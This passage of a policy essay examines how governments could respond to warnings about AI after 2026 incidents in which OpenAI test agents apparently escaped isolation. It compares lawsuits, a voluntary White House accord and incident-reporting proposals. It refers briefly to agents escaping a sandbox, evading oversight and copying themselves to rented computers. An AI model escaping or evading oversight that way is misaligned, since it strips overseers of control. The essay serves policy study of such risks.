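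California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has done the most to respond so far, using older laws. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. The lawsuit may deter another attack, but it came four months after this one, too late to stop the agents. A way to stop them may not exist yet. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. The states' authority is also in dispute, because President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety.

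### Testing institutes, the accord and Congress

The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute have some of the best testers in any government, but neither can order a developer to change or withdraw a model. Mehta points out that CAISI also has no mandate to require incident reports, and that in 2025 the US government shifted its focus to setting standards and supporting innovation. The UK institute can tell ministers what it finds, as it did with the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, but such a strategic warning does not oblige ministers to act.

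In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release. On 29 September he and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company is to monitor its models, for example to prevent hacking, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and a board committee then review the company. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates the White House set in December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January as well.

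The accord could help warnings reach a company's board, because an auditor who reports to the board can bypass a manager who does not want to hear them. The analyst in Israel's Unit 8200 had no such route after a colonel dismissed her objections in 2023. But the accord is voluntary, and a board answers mainly to the company's owners, who may lose money from a halt.

No federal law yet fills the gap. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that a new task force will examine whether companies should have to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. The task force's report is due around the beginning of February 2027. Congress has the authority and means to go further than any of these bodies, but nobody can require it to respond to a warning. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of state attorneys general urged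 Congress in a letter to regulate immediately, citing the incidents and the fears of industry insiders, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

The second premise therefore holds in part. Developers and public officials have received real warnings about AI, some of them specific. But most recipients outside the companies lacked the power to stop the activity they were warned about, the technical means to do so, or any duty to reply. That weakens the case for blaming them under the third premise, because an official who fails to act for lack of authority has not made a bad decision, though the people who designed the office without that authority may have made one.

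### Proposals that assign a response

Several researchers have published designs that specify a response to a warning. The designs differ mainly in who must act and how strong the evidence must be.

Mehta's design borrows from the rules that governments imposed on banks after the 2008 financial crisis. It covers systems that developers use inside their own companies, which is where the 2026 incidents began. In its first layer, "finders", such as company testers and outside researchers, send a government coordinator reports of dangerous abilities, signs that a model is evading oversight, security breaches and hidden faults in a model's behaviour. The coordinator ranks each report by severity and passes it to a working group for that kind of danger. Each group already has a written plan for isolating a network, revoking access, warning others or alerting the National Security Council, so nobody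 has to decide during the emergency who is responsible. Group members from a company step aside when the group handles that company's reports.

The second layer tightens controls automatically as risk grows. One of its three measures, Effective Compute-at-Risk, is the product

ECAR = C × A × R

where C is the effective computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach, meaning how many users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models. Suppose C is 10 and A is 0.8. If R is 0.05 because the model runs in isolation, the score is 0.4. If engineers connect it to many other systems and R rises to 0.5, the score rises to 4, and the developer must accept stricter controls, such as fewer tools for the model and more frequent audits.

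The weakness is that someone has to estimate R. Before the Hugging Face attack, an assessor would have given the agents a low R because OpenAI was testing them in isolation, but the isolation failed. Mehta partly anticipates this by setting a minimum R for highly capable models, so that a sandbox never makes one look harmless.

A second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by the experts' independence and their access to the model. In Mehta's provisional figures, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1, and an hour of only typing questions to it counts as 0.2. A model with few weighted hours needs larger safety margins. The third measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure.

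The coordinator would also track how fast the whole industry's risk score was rising, and would have to explain publicly any decision to depart from what the score indicated. This is close to a duty to act or justify not acting, and it is the part of the design most clearly missing from existing law. However, Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot. He admits that companies may manipulate the measures and that a government could use the reporting system to spy on or punish developers. He suggests limiting how officials use the data and ending the scheme on a set date unless legislators renew it.

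*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes making both reporting and repair compulsory. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer would write a "national security case", an argument backed by evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would coordinate containment where necessary. It could then inspect the model to find the cause and require the reporting developer and all other relevant developers to fix the weakness.

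This definition removes the need to wait for an injury, because a near miss can disprove a claim just as a disaster can. If OpenAI had made such a case for its tests and claimed that agents could not leave them, the alert of 27 June would have been reportable the next day. Ortega's scheme applies only after public release, though he allows that developers could write the same kind of case for internal use. After 2026, that extension looks more urgent than the rules for released systems.

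Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a channel modelled on CRITIC for a hypothetical government project, and pays more attention than Ortega or Mehta to the person who first sees the danger. A report of a dangerous capability would go at once to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team, so that no single reader could bury it. Staff who disagreed with a decision could use a dissent channel that had to resolve their complaint, and a representative could argue the complaint for them so that they stayed anonymous. Either staff or leaders could start an emergency pause, and the project would have to show that it was safe to continue before each new stage of development. This last rule would apply to the decision to restart, which OpenAI got wrong in July.

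Mengesha and colleagues ask what a state would need to be able to do across many possible AI disasters, rather than which disaster is most likely. If a model copied itself to rented computers, for example, someone would have to notice, an agency would have to take charge, and that agency would need the legal power to shut the computers down. They build eight scenarios in each of four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. They define each government ability as an action paired with a target, such as "contain" and "deployment". Raters then judge whether the ability applies to a scenario, whether the state could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also score how well it would work and how much harm it might do to others.

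### The case for spending on response

The simplest argument for focusing on response is that nobody has to answer the warnings already given, and nobody would have to answer another precise report. The attorneys general have written to Congress, the UK institute has described what models can do, and the Commission has incident reports on file.

Response capacity is also useful whichever danger comes. Mengesha and colleagues ranked abilities under five rules that a government might adopt, from "useful in any future" to "needed in the worst case". Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly all of them. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to end a crisis outright, under which containment ranked above coordination. A government could therefore start on these two abilities without first agreeing how likely an AI disaster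 is.

Their results for loss of control suggest a larger budget. In some of those scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities they rated had no substitute. If each of the 12 worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only about 28 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent each, they would all work together about 54 per cent of the time. A government that builds only half of such a system may therefore get very little benefit from its spending.

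This evidence is thin, as Mengesha and colleagues admit. They rated only 13 of 65 abilities, with at most two raters for each, all from the research team. They offer a method with an example. Still, the idea that coordination helps in most emergencies does not depend much on their ratings, and Britain's preparation for the wrong pandemic shows the risk of planning for one scenario.

Another reason is that governments can lose the means to respond if they delay. Barnett lists 15 developments that would make it harder for governments to restrain AI and judges five almost impossible to reverse, including the training of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which a government can find and monitor, but running a finished one may take only a few. A government that received even a perfect warning after training could then no longer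 act on it. Barnett argues that tracking chips now would preserve the option to restrain AI at relatively small cost.

### The case for spending on detection

A duty to act needs a reliable trigger. Mengesha and colleagues favour building response capacity, but they observe that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block action altogether. Officials bound by a vague trigger will either respond to false alarms until they lose support or find reasons to think it has not been met.

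Better evidence also lets the same staff examine more of the serious cases. Suppose a new agency receives 10,000 incident reports a year, of which 20 describe serious dangers, and can examine only 200 properly. If it picks those 200 at random, it will examine an average of 0.4 serious cases a year. If better monitoring cuts the reports to 500 and keeps 18 of the serious ones, a random 200 will include about seven serious cases. Ortega's broad definition of an incident would make this sorting essential.

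Precise evidence also moves reluctant leaders, as it moved Kennedy in 1962. Researchers had warned for years in general terms that AI systems might escape control, but the Commission's questions, the California subpoena and the letter to Congress all followed documented break-ins at named organisations. Other pressures also contributed, and the evidence prompted officials to act without determining how far they went, since the White House responded to the same events with a voluntary accord. Evidence also affects officials' legal authority. The Commission official reads the AI Act as covering a model in testing only if someone can show that it escaped and affected the European market.

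*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that regulating early may entrench a bad policy, while regulating late may leave people exposed. The report sees SB 53 as a way out, because the law makes companies disclose how they manage risk and lets the government check. It calls the law a first step, and recommends that California strengthen independent testing and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. One member of the writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will need people with that background.

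Gathering evidence can also become a way to put off a decision. OpenAI held back its notice to Australia until it could give a detailed account, and governments can delay legislation in the same way. The dilemma is most serious for rules that are costly and hard to undo, but it is a poor reason to delay naming an official who must answer incident reports, because legislators could easily change that arrangement if it worked badly.

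The two cases overlap more than their advocates suggest. The power to demand a company's transcripts counts as response capacity in a government's budget, but it mainly improves detection. Where the two cases compete, the size of the response ought to depend on the quality of the evidence. A rough report could justify phoning the affected organisation or halting one test, but halting a company's whole research programme would need much stronger evidence. The same logic applies to Hastings-Woodhouse's rule that staff must report a capability well before it reaches the level that requires a pause.

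### When a duty to act discourages looking

A strong duty to act may make developers less willing to look for incidents. Suppose a developer can search its records at a cost of 1, with an even chance of finding an incident. Finding one early allows repairs worth 10, so the search is worth 5 on average and the developer will do it. Now suppose the law requires a halt after any discovery, and the halt costs the developer 15. Each discovery then leaves it 5 worse off, so it does better not to search.

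The developer will search again if it fears that someone else will expose the incident. If outsiders would do so 30 per cent of the time, it will search only if its total loss from exposure would exceed about 23. At 70 per cent, a loss of just over 10 is enough, and the halt alone would exceed that. Outside auditors, protected whistleblowers and victims who can detect intrusions therefore make a duty to act easier to impose, because they reduce what a company gains by not knowing. Funding independent detection can partly replace a large fine.

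The California lawsuit gives some support to this worry. Bonta alleges that OpenAI chose "to test models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. A cautious lawyer at another company could conclude that internal warnings will become evidence against the company and advise staff to write fewer of them. But the suit also accuses OpenAI of testing without adequate monitoring, so a company that stopped looking for problems would risk being sued for that instead. The courts have not yet decided which kind of company fares worse.

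Mehta also warns that if stricter controls begin at a known level of capability, developers may conceal their progress or rush to reach that level before the rules tighten. He proposes introducing the controls gradually, with audits and penalties for false reports. Companies do not always resist stricter safety duties, perhaps because a law also binds their competitors. In August 2026, OpenAI asked for California's framework to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

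Public officials have the same incentive. An agency that must explain every decision not to act has reason to prefer fewer and vaguer reports. A legislature that imposes a duty to respond would therefore also have to stop the agency from narrowing what counts as a report. It could, for example, fix the definition in the statute and let whistleblowers and the public file reports directly, as New York will.
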